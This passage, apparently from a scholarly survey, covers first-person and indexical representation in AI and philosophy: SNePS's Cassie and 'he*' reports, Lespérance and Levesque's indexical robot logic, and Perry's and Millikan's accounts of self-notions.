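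Rapaport and colleagues trace the mistake to the meaning of the EGO node, which they call incoherent. The node stands for the proposition that B3 is whoever believes this very proposition. In Kaplan's terms, it has a character, while the other proposition nodes have contents. Lewis could treat "B3 is me" as a property that John self-ascribes, but then Cassie could not learn what John knows by coming to believe the same thing, as the rule assumes she can.

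Adding a special rule for "he*" would not solve the problem. Cassie could correctly infer from the two premises that B2 is rich, but the general rule would still lead her to conclude that she is rich too. Exempting EGO propositions from the general rule would block the false conclusion, but the rule would no longer hold for every P, and Cassie would need a further step to get from B3 to John.

### One node for John

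Rapaport, Shapiro and Wiebe (1986), in *Quasi-Indicators, Knowledge Reports, and Discourse*, removed both B3 and the EGO proposition from the report. This was a technical report from June 1986, the year in which the journal article with the EGO network appeared. They represented "John knows that he* is rich" as Know(B2, Rich(B2)), with the same node for the knower and for the person his knowledge is about. A single rule then covers every case:

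∀P ∀m ∀n [Know(m, P(n)) → P(n)]

Here P is any property, and m and n are individuals as Cassie thinks of them, not names. If Cassie believes that m knows that n has P, she may conclude that n has P. The authors repeated the conversation with the new network:

1. The user says "You are poor", and Cassie stores Poor(B1), where B1 is her node for herself.
2. The user says "John knows that he is rich", and Cassie stores Know(B2, Rich(B2)), where B2 has the name "John".
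3. Cassie applies the rule, with B2 as both m and n, and concludes Rich(B2).
4. To express this conclusion in English, she uses the name she has for B2 and says "I infer John is rich".

In English, the subject has to change from "he*" in the premise to "John" in the conclusion, because the pronoun's reference depends on the clause around it. Nothing has to change in the network, because the node for Rich(B2) is already there as the object of John's knowledge, and the rule only marks it as a belief of Cassie's. Later, the program that produces Cassie's sentences expresses B2 with a pronoun inside the report and with a name outside it.

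Adam Grove's logic of knowledge (1995) also gives the right conclusion, but it uses a symbol `me` whose reference depends on the point of view, and the rule replaces `me` with a term for the knower. In that logic, Cassie ends up believing something only similar to what John knows. Rapaport and his colleagues count it as an advantage of SNePS that Cassie believes the same proposition, just as Perry's store manager can believe what the shopper believes.

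The new network is essentially the one that Rapaport and Shapiro had rejected in 1984. Rapaport and his colleagues now argued that it was ambiguous only if B2 was a name. If the name "John" has its own proposition, "John believes that John is rich" can have a different network, the one with B4 in the table. They also withdrew the objection that a single node for John would be both inside and outside his belief space, since every node is in Cassie's mind. She believes that the person John believes to be rich is the believer himself.

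They still had to distinguish *de se* reports from *de re* reports about the same person, as with Perry's shopper at the mirror. Suppose Cassie knows that the man in the mirror is the shopper, B8, and hears that the shopper believes of that man that he is making a mess. If she stored Believe(B8, Mess(B8)), she would be reporting the discovery that he has not yet made. The authors discuss a case with the same structure, and their solution is a second node for the person the belief is about:

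Before the discovery: Believe(B8, Mess(B10)), and Cassie believes that B8 = B10

After the discovery: Believe(B8, Mess(B8))

When the shopper recognizes himself in the mirror, Cassie can add that he too believes that B8 = B10.

A drawback of this solution is that Cassie must create a new node for the man in the mirror even though she recognizes him. Normally she reuses her existing node for a person she recognizes. For example, if she knows that Scott wrote *Waverley* and hears that the author of *Waverley* is in the next room, she uses her node for Scott. Rapaport and his colleagues accept that the network with one node can also represent a *de re* report. The difference between the two kinds of report therefore depends on how Cassie builds her networks, and the network alone does not guarantee it.

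Wilks, Afzal Ballim and Eric Dietrich had objected in 1989 that "he*" was a problem of English usage, not of representation. Rapaport and his colleagues partly agreed, and their new network has no special node for "he*". But they argued that it must still capture what "he*" contributes to a report. Bertrand Russell's analysis of "The F is G" as "Exactly one thing is F, and it is G" similarly captures what "the" contributes without a symbol for it. They added that some languages, such as Tuburi, have separate pronouns for this use, so English just doesn't mark a distinction that its speakers also make.

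### Cassie's own node

Without the EGO arc, Cassie needed another way to represent herself, and she was given an "I"-pointer. SNePS already had a "now"-pointer, which picks out the node for the present moment in a story and moves to a new node as the story advances. The program sets the "I"-pointer to a node, B1 in the example, at the start of a conversation and leaves it there. When a user tells Cassie "You are poor", she stores the information about B1, and when she expresses B1 she says "I". While she reports what someone else believes, the program doesn't use the pointer, so she expresses the node for that person's "I" as "he*" or "she*".

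Cassie therefore represents her own first-person beliefs differently from John's. For John's, she uses his ordinary node twice, as the believer and as the person the belief is about. She stores her own belief that she is poor as Poor(B1), with no mention of a believer. B1 is also an ordinary node. The pointer makes it hers, but the pointer is part of the program, not the network, so Cassie has no belief that B1 is her. The first-personal element lies outside what she believes, as it does on Lewis's account.

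The program sets the "I"-pointer once and keeps it, as with the variable `me` in the copied process, but the pointer stays correct after copying and `me` does not. If we copy Cassie's network and its pointer, the copy's pointer points to the copy's own B1. If a user then tells the copy "You are rich", the copy stores this about its own node and says "I am rich", while the original still says "I am poor". This works because the program always connects the node with "you" when a user speaks to Cassie and with "I" when she replies.

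### Predicting an action and performing it

Rapaport hoped in 1986 that SNePS would bear on the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's claim that machines cannot be agents because they lack a first-person perspective. The EGO arc allowed the system to have a belief that it could express as "I am a computer", and the "I"-pointer preserves this ability. This ability shows that Cassie follows the rule for the word "I", but a first-person thought normally does more than produce a sentence.

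His own example concerns action. Mary is the tallest woman in Muir Woods, and a tree is about to fall on her. If she believes only that a tree is about to fall on the tallest woman in Muir Woods, she is unlikely to move. If she believes that it is about to fall on her*, she will. We could give Cassie a rule for predicting this:

Believe(x, a tree is about to fall on x) → x moves

The repeated x limits the rule to people with the first-person belief. If Mary doesn't realize that she is the tallest woman, Cassie has a separate node for the woman Mary has in mind, and the rule doesn't apply. The same rule works for anyone else in the woods, so it groups people the way Perry's states of believing do.

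Suppose a user tells Cassie that a tree is about to fall on *her*. She stores this as a belief about B1 and replies that she understands that a tree is about to fall on her. The rule doesn't apply yet because it requires her to believe that she believes this, and Rapaport and his colleagues allow that Cassie can believe something without believing that she does. If she also had that further belief, she would infer that B1 moves, and she could announce "I will move". This would be a prediction, like the one about Mary, and wouldn't make the computer move.

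A paralysed woman under the tree can't move either, yet she would still think "A tree is about to fall on me". Unlike Cassie at this stage, she wants to get away and would try to if she could. In 1988 Rapaport and colleagues still listed intentions among the things they needed to give Cassie.

Cassie's node for herself does much more than the process number in the log. It collects what users tell her about herself, she can combine this information with her other beliefs, and it determines what she says when she uses "I". If this is enough for *de se* belief, Cassie has *de se* beliefs. But Perry's and Rapaport's examples suggest a fuller conception, on which such a belief also guides what the believer does about himself, and in these papers Cassie only talks. Her ability to report that John believes that he* is rich doesn't show whether she has *de se* beliefs, since it depends on John's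 node and would work even if she had no node for herself. The Buffalo group later connected Cassie to sensors and motors, so her beliefs about herself could also affect what her body did.

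## Logics of what a robot must know in order to act, from 1985

Cassie could predict that Mary would run from the falling tree, but she could not move. Researchers in robot planning started with movement, asking what information a robot needs before it can carry out a plan. Their early answers required information that a robot can do without, which led them to first-person knowledge.

A planning program looks for a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal. Until the 1980s, nearly all of these programs assumed that the planner knew every relevant fact. In *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* (1985), Robert Moore of the research institute SRI International dropped this assumption. An agent with incomplete knowledge has to work out whether it knows enough to carry out a plan and, if not, how to learn the rest.

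*Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore 1985) summarized Moore's main thesis, that the knowledge an action requires is knowledge of what action to take. Someone who wants to phone Smith may know that he has to dial Smith's number and still not know what to do, because he doesn't know whether dialling Smith's number is dialling 221-1111 or 221-1112. He knows the general procedure for dialling and lacks only the number. Moore treated complex plans the same way. Someone with the plan "If P is true, do A, otherwise do B" has to know whether P is true, or he won't know which action the plan describes.

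On this theory, an agent *a* can achieve a goal by an action if *a* knows which action it is, knows that *a* can do it next, and knows that *a*'s doing it will bring about the goal. Moore suggested defining an action like putting one block on another in terms of arm movements to the blocks' positions, so the robot has to know those positions.

This requires too much of a robot that knows only that there is a block in front of it. The robot can step forward and pick up the block without knowing which block it is or which square the block is on. Knowing the square would not be enough anyway, because a robot that has lost track of its own position can't tell which way the square is. The repeated *a* in Moore's definition causes a similar problem. A robot named ROB can know that ROB's next step will succeed without realizing that it is ROB, and it can know that its own next step will succeed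 without having heard of ROB.

### Pengi

Philip Agre and David Chapman avoided coordinates and names altogether. Their paper *Pengi* (1987) describes a program that plays a video game in which a penguin moves through a maze of ice blocks and kicks them at the bees chasing it. They granted that people often make and follow plans, but thought moment-to-moment improvisation was central to everyday activity, and designed Pengi to act without an explicit model of the world.

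A conventional program might store the fact `(at block-213 427 991)`. *Situated Activity*, a set of course notes on this approach, contrasts such facts with representations like `the-block-I'm-pushing` and `the-bee-on-the-other-side-of-this-block-next-to-me`. These identify a thing by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing. When the agent starts to push a different block, `the-block-I'm-pushing` applies to the new one, so one rule covers every block and the program never has to search through the blocks to find one that fits.

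The "I" in these labels is there for human readers. In the program, `the-block-I'm-pushing` is a single symbol. It concerns the player but has no part that stands for the player, which makes the player an unarticulated constituent. The program can leave the player out because every relation it tracks is a relation to the same player. But it couldn't use a list of the blocks' coordinates unless it had some way to relate those coordinates to its own position.

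### The logic of Lespérance and Levesque

Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque in Toronto wanted a logic that could express both kinds of information and the relations between them. They presented it for robots in *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* (1990) and at greater length in *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action* (1995). Lespérance had already applied an earlier version to a phone call that might be long distance. Even a caller who knows the full number needs to know how his own location relates to the one he is calling.

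In this logic a formula is true or false at an index *e* = (*w*, *a*, *t*) of a possible world, an agent and a time. An index is in effect one of Lewis's centred worlds. For example, HOLDING(*x*) is true at (*w*, *a*, *t*) if *a* is holding *x* at *t* in *w*. The main symbols work as follows, where θ is a term, φ is a formula and δ is an action.

| Expression | Value or truth condition at (*w*, *a*, *t*) |
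|---|---|
| **self** | The agent *a* |
| **now** | The time *t* |
| **here** | The position of *a* at *t*, short for Pos(**self**) |
| **By**(θ, φ) | φ is true at (*w*, *b*, *t*), where θ denotes agent *b* |
| **At**(θ, φ) | φ is true at (*w*, *a*, *t*′), where θ denotes time *t*′ |
| **Does**(δ, θ) | *a* does δ from *t* until the time that θ denotes |
| □φ | φ is true at (*w*\*, *a*, *t*) for every world *w*\* that shares the history of *w* up to *t* |
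| **Know**(φ) | φ is true at every index that *K* relates to (*w*, *a*, *t*) |

*K* is the accessibility relation for knowledge. The pair ((*w*, *a*, *t*), (*w*′, *a*′, *t*′)) belongs to *K* if, as far as agent *a* knows at time *t* in world *w*, the actual world may be *w*′, he himself may be *a*′ and the time may be *t*′. Lespérance and Levesque require *K* to be reflexive, so that nobody knows anything false, and transitive, so that anyone who knows something knows that he knows it.

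Because *K* relates whole indices, an agent can know which world is actual without knowing who he is. For Lewis's god on the tallest mountain, *K* relates (*w*, *a*, *t*) both to itself and to (*w*, *b*, *t*), where *b* is the god on the coldest mountain. The world is the same at both indices, so he knows every proposition about it. But "**self** lives on the tallest mountain" is true at only one of them, so he doesn't know that he lives there.

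The definition of ability uses three abbreviations, in which ◇ means "it is possible that" and ⊃ means "if … then":

**PhyPoss**(δ) = ◇∃*v* **Does**(δ, *v*)

**AfterNec**(δ, φ) = □∀*v* (**Does**(δ, *v*) ⊃ **At**(*v*, φ))

**Res**(δ, φ) = **PhyPoss**(δ) ∧ **AfterNec**(δ, φ)

So **Res**(δ, φ) is true if the agent can physically do δ next and φ is bound to hold when he has done it. **Can**(δ, φ) means that **self** is able to achieve φ by doing δ. For a single action,

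**Can**(δ, φ) = ∃*d* **Know**(*d* = δ ∧ **Res**(δ, φ))

Definitions for complex actions build on this one:

**Can**(**skip**, φ) = **Know**(φ)

**Can**((δ₁; δ₂), φ) = **Can**(δ₁, **Can**(δ₂, φ))

**Can**(**if**(ψ, δ₁, δ₂), φ) = (**Know**(ψ) ∧ **Can**(δ₁, φ)) ∨ (**Know**(¬ψ) ∧ **Can**(δ₂, φ))

The action **skip** does nothing, so an agent can achieve φ by it only if he knows that φ already holds. An agent can achieve a goal by δ₁ followed by δ₂ if he can use δ₁ to reach a state in which he can achieve the goal by δ₂. He needn't know at the start everything he will need to know for δ₂. The definitions don't cover loops of indefinite length. Moore's do, but Lespérance and Levesque faulted them for not requiring the agent to know that the loop will end.

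The quantifier ∃*d* in front of **Know** keeps Moore's requirement that the agent know which action δ is, but *d* ranges only over primitive actions, such as sending a grasping signal to one's hand. These are the same for an agent wherever he is, and he can know them without knowing which block he will grasp. The definition also contains no name for the agent. **Res**(δ, φ) concerns whichever agent is at the centre of the index, so he must know that the goal will hold if *he himself* acts.

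### Fetching a block and reading a map

Lespérance and Levesque's robot ROB lives on a grid of squares. It can move forward one square, turn right or left, sense whether there is an object on its own square and what shape the object is, pick an object up, and put it down. Objects don't block its way.

Suppose ROB is at (3,5), facing north, and there is a block at (3,6). Someone nearby tells it that there is a block one step ahead. ROB believes him, and it also knows that its hand is empty, but it has no idea of its coordinates or of the direction it is facing. Its knowledge is

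**Know**(∃*x*(OBJECT(*x*) ∧ RPOS(*x*) = (1,0)) ∧ ¬∃*y* HOLDING(*y*))

RPOS(*x*) is the position of *x* relative to the agent, with steps ahead as the first coordinate and steps to the left as the second. Lespérance and Levesque prove that a robot with this knowledge can get hold of a block by doing FORWARD and then PICKUP. The proof comes to this:

1. At every index that ROB can't rule out, the agent has a block one step ahead. At one index the agent is at (3,5) facing north, with the block at (3,6). At another it is at (40,12) facing east, with the block at (41,12).
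2. FORWARD moves the agent one square in the direction it faces and leaves the block where it was. At each of these indices, the agent ends up on the block's square with its hand still empty.
3. The logic assumes that agents remember what they knew and know what they have done. ROB will therefore know, after the step, that there is a block **here**.
4. PICKUP works for any agent that shares a square with an object and is holding nothing, so after the step **Can**(PICKUP, ∃*x* HOLDING(*x*)) will be true.
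5. Since all this holds at every index ROB can't rule out, ROB knows it before it moves. Therefore **Can**((FORWARD; PICKUP), ∃*x* HOLDING(*x*)) is already true.

After the step, ROB is at (3,6). If it knew only that there was a block at (3,6), it could not rely on PICKUP even though it was standing on the right square, because for all it knew it might be at (40,12). Lespérance and Levesque show that this knowledge isn't enough, and that knowing there is a block where ROB is isn't enough either, because the robot may not realize that it is ROB. It would then be like Perry in the supermarket if he had known only that John Perry was making a mess.

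The goal as stated is to hold some object, which seems too weak, because ROB could achieve it even if the block under it vanished and another appeared in its hand. Lespérance and Levesque therefore also prove that ROB can achieve the goal of holding an object that was on its square just before it did PICKUP, still without needing to know which object that is.

Now suppose that, before ROB moves, it learns that it is facing north and that the block ahead is the pyramid, a landmark that its map places at (3,6). It can then work out where it is. If *x*-coordinates increase to the east and *y*-coordinates to the north, and we measure directions anticlockwise from east, north is 90°. Lespérance and Levesque define relative position as

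RPOS(*x*) = (POS(*x*) − **here**) × ROT(−ORI)

Here ORI is the direction the agent faces, and ROT(*o*) is the matrix for a rotation by the angle *o*. One step ahead of an agent facing north is (1,0) × ROT(90°) = (0,1) on the map. So ROB subtracts (0,1) from the position of the pyramid:

**here** = (3,6) − (0,1) = (3,5)

| What ROB knows | Formula inside **Know** | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
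| There is a block one step ahead | ∃*x*(OBJECT(*x*) ∧ RPOS(*x*) = (1,0)) | Indexical |
| The pyramid is one step ahead | RPOS(PYRAMID) = (1,0) | Indexical |
| It is facing north | ORI = 90° | Indexical |
| The pyramid is at (3,6) | POS(PYRAMID) = (3,6) | Objective, if the pyramid stays put |
| It is at (3,5) | **here** = (3,5) | Indexical |

The conclusion is indexical even though it contains coordinates, because it would be false for a robot on any other square. ROB could not have drawn it from the map alone, however detailed. ROB also needed to know which way it was facing, because the pyramid is one step ahead of other robots too, such as one at (3,7) facing south, at (2,6) facing east or at (4,6) facing west.

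Once ROB knows that it is at (3,5), it can use the rest of the map. If the map places a charger at (3,9), ROB can work out that the charger is four steps ahead. But to tell another robot "ROB is at (3,5)", it also has to know that **self** = ROB.

In Lespérance and Levesque's map example, the robot is already on the landmark's square and finds out where it is by sensing the landmark's shape. They write this as **Can**(SENSE, **Know**(**here** = *p*)), which is stronger than their definition allows. This would require the robot to know beforehand that sensing will show it to be at *p*, and it can't know that while, as far as it knows, it might be somewhere else. The example does support the weaker **Res**(SENSE, **Know**(**here** = *p*)), which means that sensing will in fact tell the robot where it is.

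A robot doesn't even need to know an object's relative position to reach it. If it knows that there is a block somewhere within *k* squares ahead, it can move forward and sense, up to *k* times, until it reaches the block. Lespérance and Levesque conclude that the robot only has to know of some procedure that will take it there. "Go to where the block is" is therefore difficult to treat as an action, because it covers anything that gets the robot to the block and so resembles a goal. They suggest an operator **CanAch**(φ), which is true if **Can**(δ, φ) is true for some action δ.

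### Plans that contain "now"

Most of this carries over from agents to times. In 1994 Lespérance and Levesque, in *An Argument for Indexical Representations in Temporal Reasoning*, argued that plans need a term for the present. Ismail, in *Now* (2012), illustrates their approach with a plan for crossing a street:

**if**(**At**(**now**, WALKLIGHTON), CROSS, **noOp**)

Under the plan, the agent crosses if the walk light is on now and otherwise does nothing. The term **now** refers to the time when the agent carries out the plan. If it referred to the time when the agent stored the plan, say 9:00, an agent that reached the kerb at 9:20 would act on whether the light had been on twenty minutes earlier. If the designer wrote in 9:20 instead, the plan would fail whenever the agent was late. As Ismail reads the argument, only the plan has to be indexical, not the reasoning about it.

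Even in the plan, the word **now** is optional. By the definition of **At**, the formula **At**(**now**, φ) is true at exactly the same indices as φ, so the condition could be just WALKLIGHTON. The plan would still depend on the present, because the agent checks the light when it reaches that line.

A stored belief about the present is harder to handle than a plan because it soon becomes false. An agent that stores "It is raining now" would have to revise it a minute later, along with every other sentence that contains "now". In 1995 Lespérance and Levesque suggested replacing "now" in these sentences with a new constant, say *c*, and adding *c* = **now**. As time passes, the agent has to update only this equation. Ismail objects that, by ordinary reasoning with equations, the agent could infer "It is raining now" from "It is raining at *c*" and *c* = **now**, and store it, so its designer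 would have to block the inference. He also finds it unnatural for an agent to erase a belief every time the clock ticks.

"I" doesn't need updating in this way, because a robot doesn't turn into another robot as time passes. Morgan (2018), in *Temporal indexicals are essential*, argues that this difference between "I" and "now" matters for people too. Morgan thinks that beliefs about time make a better case than beliefs about oneself for the claim that action needs indexical beliefs. Those who deny the claim can reply to the case from "I" that the reasons for an action need not be about the agent, or that thoughts expressed with "I" are not really indexical.

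In *The Situation Calculus with Sensing and Indexical Knowledge*, Scherl, Levesque and Lespérance (1995) added indexical knowledge to the situation calculus, a logic that roboticists already used. In this logic, a term for a situation typically records the sequence of actions that led to it. Their work was part of a project that used the situation calculus both as a theory of how reasoning, perception and action relate and as the basis of a programming language for robots. Devika Subramanian and John Woodfill had added indexical entities to the situation calculus in 1989, but Lespérance and Levesque thought this insufficient for reading maps, which requires an agent to relate indexical to absolute positions.

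### Robots that reason about each other

ROB is alone on its grid. When several robots reason about each other, it also matters how each of them thinks of the others. Suppose that a broken robot named *a* knows that a maintenance robot named *b* knows that *a* needs help. Standard logics of knowledge have an operator for each agent and would write this as *K*ₐ*K*ᵦ Help(*a*), which doesn't specify how the broken robot thinks of the maintenance robot or of itself. It may think of the maintenance robot by the name "*b*" or as the robot over there with the toolbox. It may also think of the robot that needs help by the name "*a*" or as itself. If it doesn't know that its own name is "*a*", it has reason to expect help only if it thinks of that robot as itself.

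The standard notation uses a single letter both for an agent and for its name. Grove (1995), in *Naming and identity in epistemic logic part II*, distinguished agents from the names they use for each other. He evaluated formulas at pairs of a world and an agent, which let him interpret the term "me". Epstein and Naumov's *Epistemic Logic of Know-Who* (2021) builds on models that Grove developed with Joseph Halpern. It identifies the principles about knowing who someone is that are valid whatever names are available.

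More recent "egocentric" logics don't mention the agent in their formulas at all. In *De Re and De Dicto Knowledge in Egocentric Setting* (2023), a formula such as "is a logician" expresses a property that agents have or lack. The notation *w*, *a* ⊩ φ means that agent *a* has the property φ in world *w*. **K**φ is then the property of knowing φ about oneself:

*w*, *a* ⊩ **K**φ if and only if *w*′, *a* ⊩ φ for every world *w*′ that *a* cannot distinguish from *w*

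The logic has two further operators for knowing who has a property. Someone knows *de dicto* that the logician is Lia if the logician is named "Lia" in every world the knower can't rule out, even if a different girl has that name in each world. Someone may instead know *de re* that the logician is the girl with the long braid, even without knowing that girl's name. The paper proves that neither kind of knowledge can be defined in terms of the other.

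Despite its name, the egocentric logic is less suited to representing first-person ignorance than the robot logic of 1990. Its accessibility relation varies the world but keeps the agent fixed. A god who knows which world is actual has no other world to consider, so if he lives on the tallest mountain, he knows that he does. To represent him as ignorant of this, we would have to add a second world where the gods have traded places. Lewis rejected that reply to his argument. The war hero is easier to represent, because there can be worlds where the name "Fritchey" belongs to someone else. In Lespérance and Levesque's logic, *K* can change the agent as well as the world, so one world is enough to represent both gods' ignorance.

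*An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (2025) presents the newest of these logics, which treats awareness of an agent as knowledge that the agent exists. This knowledge can again be *de re* or *de dicto*. A broken robot might be aware of a particular maintenance robot it has seen (*de re*), or know only that the factory has one (*de dicto*). The paper gives a complete set of rules for how these two kinds of awareness interact with ordinary knowledge.

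### Does the robot need a term for itself?

In the grid examples, ROB's indexical knowledge gives it the ability to fetch the block, which seems to support the essential-indexical thesis. But **self** is a term in the language that Lespérance and Levesque use to describe ROB, and they don't intend it to correspond to any particular natural-language word. Some descriptions of an agent in that language don't need **self** at all. For example, they allow a predicate THIRSTY that takes no argument and is true at an index if the agent of that index is thirsty at its time.

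The semantics doesn't specify how an agent stores what it knows. Imagine a robot with three internal states, SEARCH, AHEAD and ARRIVED. A sensor puts it into AHEAD when there is a block one step in front of it and its hand is empty. In AHEAD it moves forward and goes into ARRIVED, and in ARRIVED it closes its hand. We can define *K* for such robots as relating two indices whenever their agents are in the same internal state. This relation is reflexive and transitive, as the logic requires. Whenever such a robot is in AHEAD, there is a block one step ahead of it, so it knows that there is a block one step ahead of **self**. It also meets the definition of **Can** for fetching the block, because in ARRIVED it knows that the block is **here**. The robot forgets too much to satisfy the logic's general assumption about memory, but to fetch the block it needs to remember only one fact for one step.

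None of the three states contains a part that stands for the robot, so the logic can describe a robot's indexical knowledge from outside even when the robot has no term for itself. Defenders of the essential-indexical thesis can count AHEAD as an indexical belief, but then a robot needs only a sensor and two changes of state to have such a belief. If they set a stricter requirement for belief, the grid examples no longer support them, because this robot fetches its block without meeting it. Cappelen and Dever later used a different robot example to argue against the thesis.

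**Can** also concerns only what an agent is able to do. A robot with ROB's knowledge but no interest in blocks would satisfy every formula in the fetching example while standing still. The logic therefore doesn't explain how a belief leads to an action, a question Perry had left to a future philosophy of mind.

A robot that stores its beliefs as sentences could also have beliefs about itself without a term for itself. Moore designed another logic, autoepistemic logic, for agents that reason about their own beliefs. In it, L*P* means "I believe *P*" and is true for an agent just when that agent believes *P*. An agent that has the sentence *P* → L*P*, meaning "If *P* were true, I would believe it", and notices that it doesn't believe *P* can conclude that *P* is false. If two robots both store L*P*, the sentence is about each robot's own beliefs, although no part of it names either robot.

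A robot needs a term for itself so that it can connect messages about itself with what it senses and does, just as the computer with the full disk needed the name "ada". A planner that contains the sentence **self** = ROB can infer from the message that ROB is blocking a door that it should move.

Ismail argues that a term for "I" in a robot's internal language is an ordinary constant, "psychologically marked for action", rather than an indexical. The character of such a term would pick out the thinker of each thought, but only one agent ever thinks in a given robot's internal language, so the referent would always be the same. An engineer who copied ROB's program into a second robot might disagree, since she would see one symbol that refers to a different robot in each machine, as `getpid` returns a different number in each process. Ismail can reply that each robot has its own private language,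 even if the two languages look alike. On either view, the engineer could replace **self** with the constant ROB throughout the first robot's memory without changing its behaviour, provided that its program still recorded its sensor readings as facts about ROB and sent the actions it planned for ROB to its own wheels.

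## The self-concept as a name with a special role, 1986 to 2002

If the constant ROB can play the same role as **self** in a robot's memory, a term may be first-personal because of its role rather than its form. John Perry and Ruth Millikan explained human first-person thought this way, by what feeds into a mental term and what the term leads the thinker to do. Perry began with people who manage perfectly well without a particular term.

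### Weather without a place

Perry opens *Thought without Representation* (1986) with a rainy Saturday in Palo Alto. He has plans for tennis, but his son looks out of the window and says "It is raining", so Perry goes back to bed. Rain falls in some places and not in others, so the remark must be about a place to be true or false. Here the place is Palo Alto, an unarticulated constituent of the remark. If the son had just been on the phone to his brother in Murdock, the same words might have been about the weather there.

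The son leaves the place out of his sentence, but he still has to have it in mind, because he gets news of the weather in more than one town. Perry then imagines people who can leave the place out of their thoughts too. The Z-landers never leave their small country, Z-land, and hear nothing about the weather elsewhere. When a Z-lander sees rain, he takes an umbrella. His belief is true and his umbrella helps only if it is raining in Z-land, but he needs no idea of Z-land to match one to the other, because he always sees and acts in the same country. In Perry's terminology, the belief concerns Z-land without being about it.

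People often treat themselves as the Z-landers treat Z-land. In 2002 Perry gave the example of someone who sees a glass of water and drinks from it. A glass can only be within reach of a particular person, so what she sees concerns her. But she doesn't have to think that the person who sees the glass is the one about to pick it up, because her eyes and arm belong to the same body.

Now suppose Z-land gets a telephone, and a Z-lander's aunt calls from the next valley to say it is raining. If he treats her news like what he sees through the window, he will carry an umbrella even if it is sunny where he is. He has to label reports with places, and he needs a label for his own place so that he can tell which reports describe the weather there.

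The shopper in the supermarket has the same difficulty with people. When he sees sugar on the floor in front of him, he can step over it without representing himself. But a trail of sugar could come from anyone's cart, and a mirror or a loudspeaker can give him information about any shopper. When information about him arrives in a way that information about someone else could have, the way it arrives doesn't determine whom it is about, so something in his thoughts must specify that.

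### Perry's self-notions

Perry's answer, in *Self-notions* (1990), starts from notions in general. A notion is an idea of one particular thing, and it collects what the thinker believes about that thing. Some notions depend on the thing's current relation to the thinker. Suppose a man answers a phone call from a stranger. He can find out about whoever is on the line by listening, and he can affect that person by speaking. If he hears that the caller is in a hurry, he stores this in his notion of the caller, and it leads him to speak briefly. Speaking briefly works because he is talking to the same person he heard.

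Identity is another relation of this kind. Each of us stands in it to one person only, and it comes with its own ways of finding out and of acting:

1. Some ways of finding things out normally tell the finder about himself. If someone feels hungry, the hungry person is normally the one who has the feeling. Perry calls these ways of getting information normally self-informative.
2. Some ways of acting normally affect the person who acts. Someone who scratches an itch in the usual way scratches his own skin.
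3. A self-notion joins the two. It stores what its owner learns in normally self-informative ways, and it motivates actions that normally affect its owner.

A notion can refer to its owner without being his self-notion. If the shopper forms a notion of the man in the mirror, that notion is about the shopper. But looking at people in the next aisle is not a normally self-informative way of learning, and the notion leads him to chase the man.

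On this account the shopper's discovery moves a piece of information from one notion to another:

| Moment | Stored in his self-notion | Stored in another notion | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the trail | Is pushing a cart | The shopper with the torn sack: is making a mess | Goes round the counter again |
| At the mirror | Is pushing a cart | The man he sees: is making a mess | Walks faster |
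| After recognising himself | Is pushing a cart, is making a mess | The same notions, now linked to his self-notion | Looks in his cart |

The shopper believes throughout that somebody is making a mess. This belief combines with what he knows about approaching other people while he stores it in a notion of someone else, and with what he knows about handling his own cart once he stores it in his self-notion. Self-notions thus provide a first sketch of the link between belief and action that Perry's 1979 account lacked.

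The information can get there in two ways. The shopper may look down and see sugar running out of a sack in the cart he is pushing, which is close to a normally self-informative way of finding out. Or he may work it out, as Perry did, from the trail getting thicker each time he goes round. In that case he links two notions he already has, which lets him transfer what he has stored in one to the other.

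The amnesiac war hero lacks such a link. In his lecture *"Borges and I" and "I"* (2007), Perry calls him George H. and points out that he still knows a lot about himself. When he is hungry in the hospital and sees a peanut butter sandwich in front of him, he knows that he is the person it is in front of. His self-notion works as well as anyone's. But what he reads in the biography goes into a second notion, of a hero born in Brooklyn, that isn't connected to his self-notion.

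In *Myself and "I"* (1998), Perry distinguishes three kinds of self-knowledge, and George H. has all three. When he sees a sandwich within reach, he gains agent-relative knowledge. Like the woman with the glass of water, he needs no notion of himself for this. When he stores the fact that he is hungry in his self-notion, he has self-attached knowledge. When he reads that the hero was born in Brooklyn, he gains knowledge about the person he happens to be, but he can't use it to fill in a form that asks for his place of birth.

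The word "normally" in Perry's account allows for strange cases. Some philosophers have imagined a person whose nerves carry signals from another person's body. Suppose Ada's nerves are connected to Ben's legs, and she comes to think "My legs are crossed" because Ben has crossed his. It seems more natural to say that Ada is mistaken about herself than that she has a true thought about Ben. Perry's account lets us say this because the relation that defines the self-notion is identity, and only Ada is identical with Ada. If a self-notion instead referred to whatever supplied its information, her thought would be about Ben.

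### Millikan's inner name

Perry specifies what a self-notion does but doesn't require it to resemble the word "I". Those who held the essential-indexical thesis assumed that it resembles "I", and Millikan had once leaned towards this view. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* she agreed that action depends on a special way of thinking about oneself, but argued that this way of thinking is special because of its psychological role and that no thought is indexical.

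She first asks whether we learn from indexicals how we are related to things, as we must if indexicals are what enables us to act. Suppose an undated postcard from Barcelona reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome" and is signed by Alvin. The reader knows how the word "I" is related to Alvin, who wrote it, and how she herself is related to the word, which is in her hand. But she cannot work out from these facts where Alvin is or how to reach him. Similarly, someone who sees an object through trick mirrors may know that the object causes what she sees, but this would not help her reach for it in the right place.

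Conversely, people often act on relations that no indexical expresses. Someone who wants to move a trunk has to consider its weight relative to her strength. Or suppose a guard tells a prisoner that the catch on her cell door will open if she presses down with her left index finger. She only has to know how to press with that finger, and doesn't need to see or point at anything.

Millikan therefore looks for what is special about her self-term in its links to her abilities. She calls the term "@RM" and describes it as an "active" way of thinking of Ruth Millikan, one that represents a person whose behaviour she knows how to affect directly. She might also have an ordinary name or description for the same person. If she were an amnesiac sitting in Bruno's favourite berry patch, she could learn that a bear was approaching the person in Bruno's favourite berry patch and stay where she was. She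 would leave once she connected the news with @RM.

Millikan calls @RM a name mainly because a thinker can combine thoughts that contain it without checking who produced them. When Alvin says "I am tired" and Beth says "I am hungry", a listener has to check who produced each "I" before concluding that someone is both tired and hungry. When Millikan thinks that @RM is tired and that @RM is hungry, she can conclude that @RM is both, because the two thoughts contain the same term. She doesn't have to check whose head the term is in, since nobody else's thoughts occur in hers. A mind reader who could look into many heads might have to check, but that doesn't make the term's location part of what it means to the thinker. Similarly, a naturalist can tell from the colour of a chameleon's back what it has been sitting on, but the colour doesn't mean this to the chameleon.

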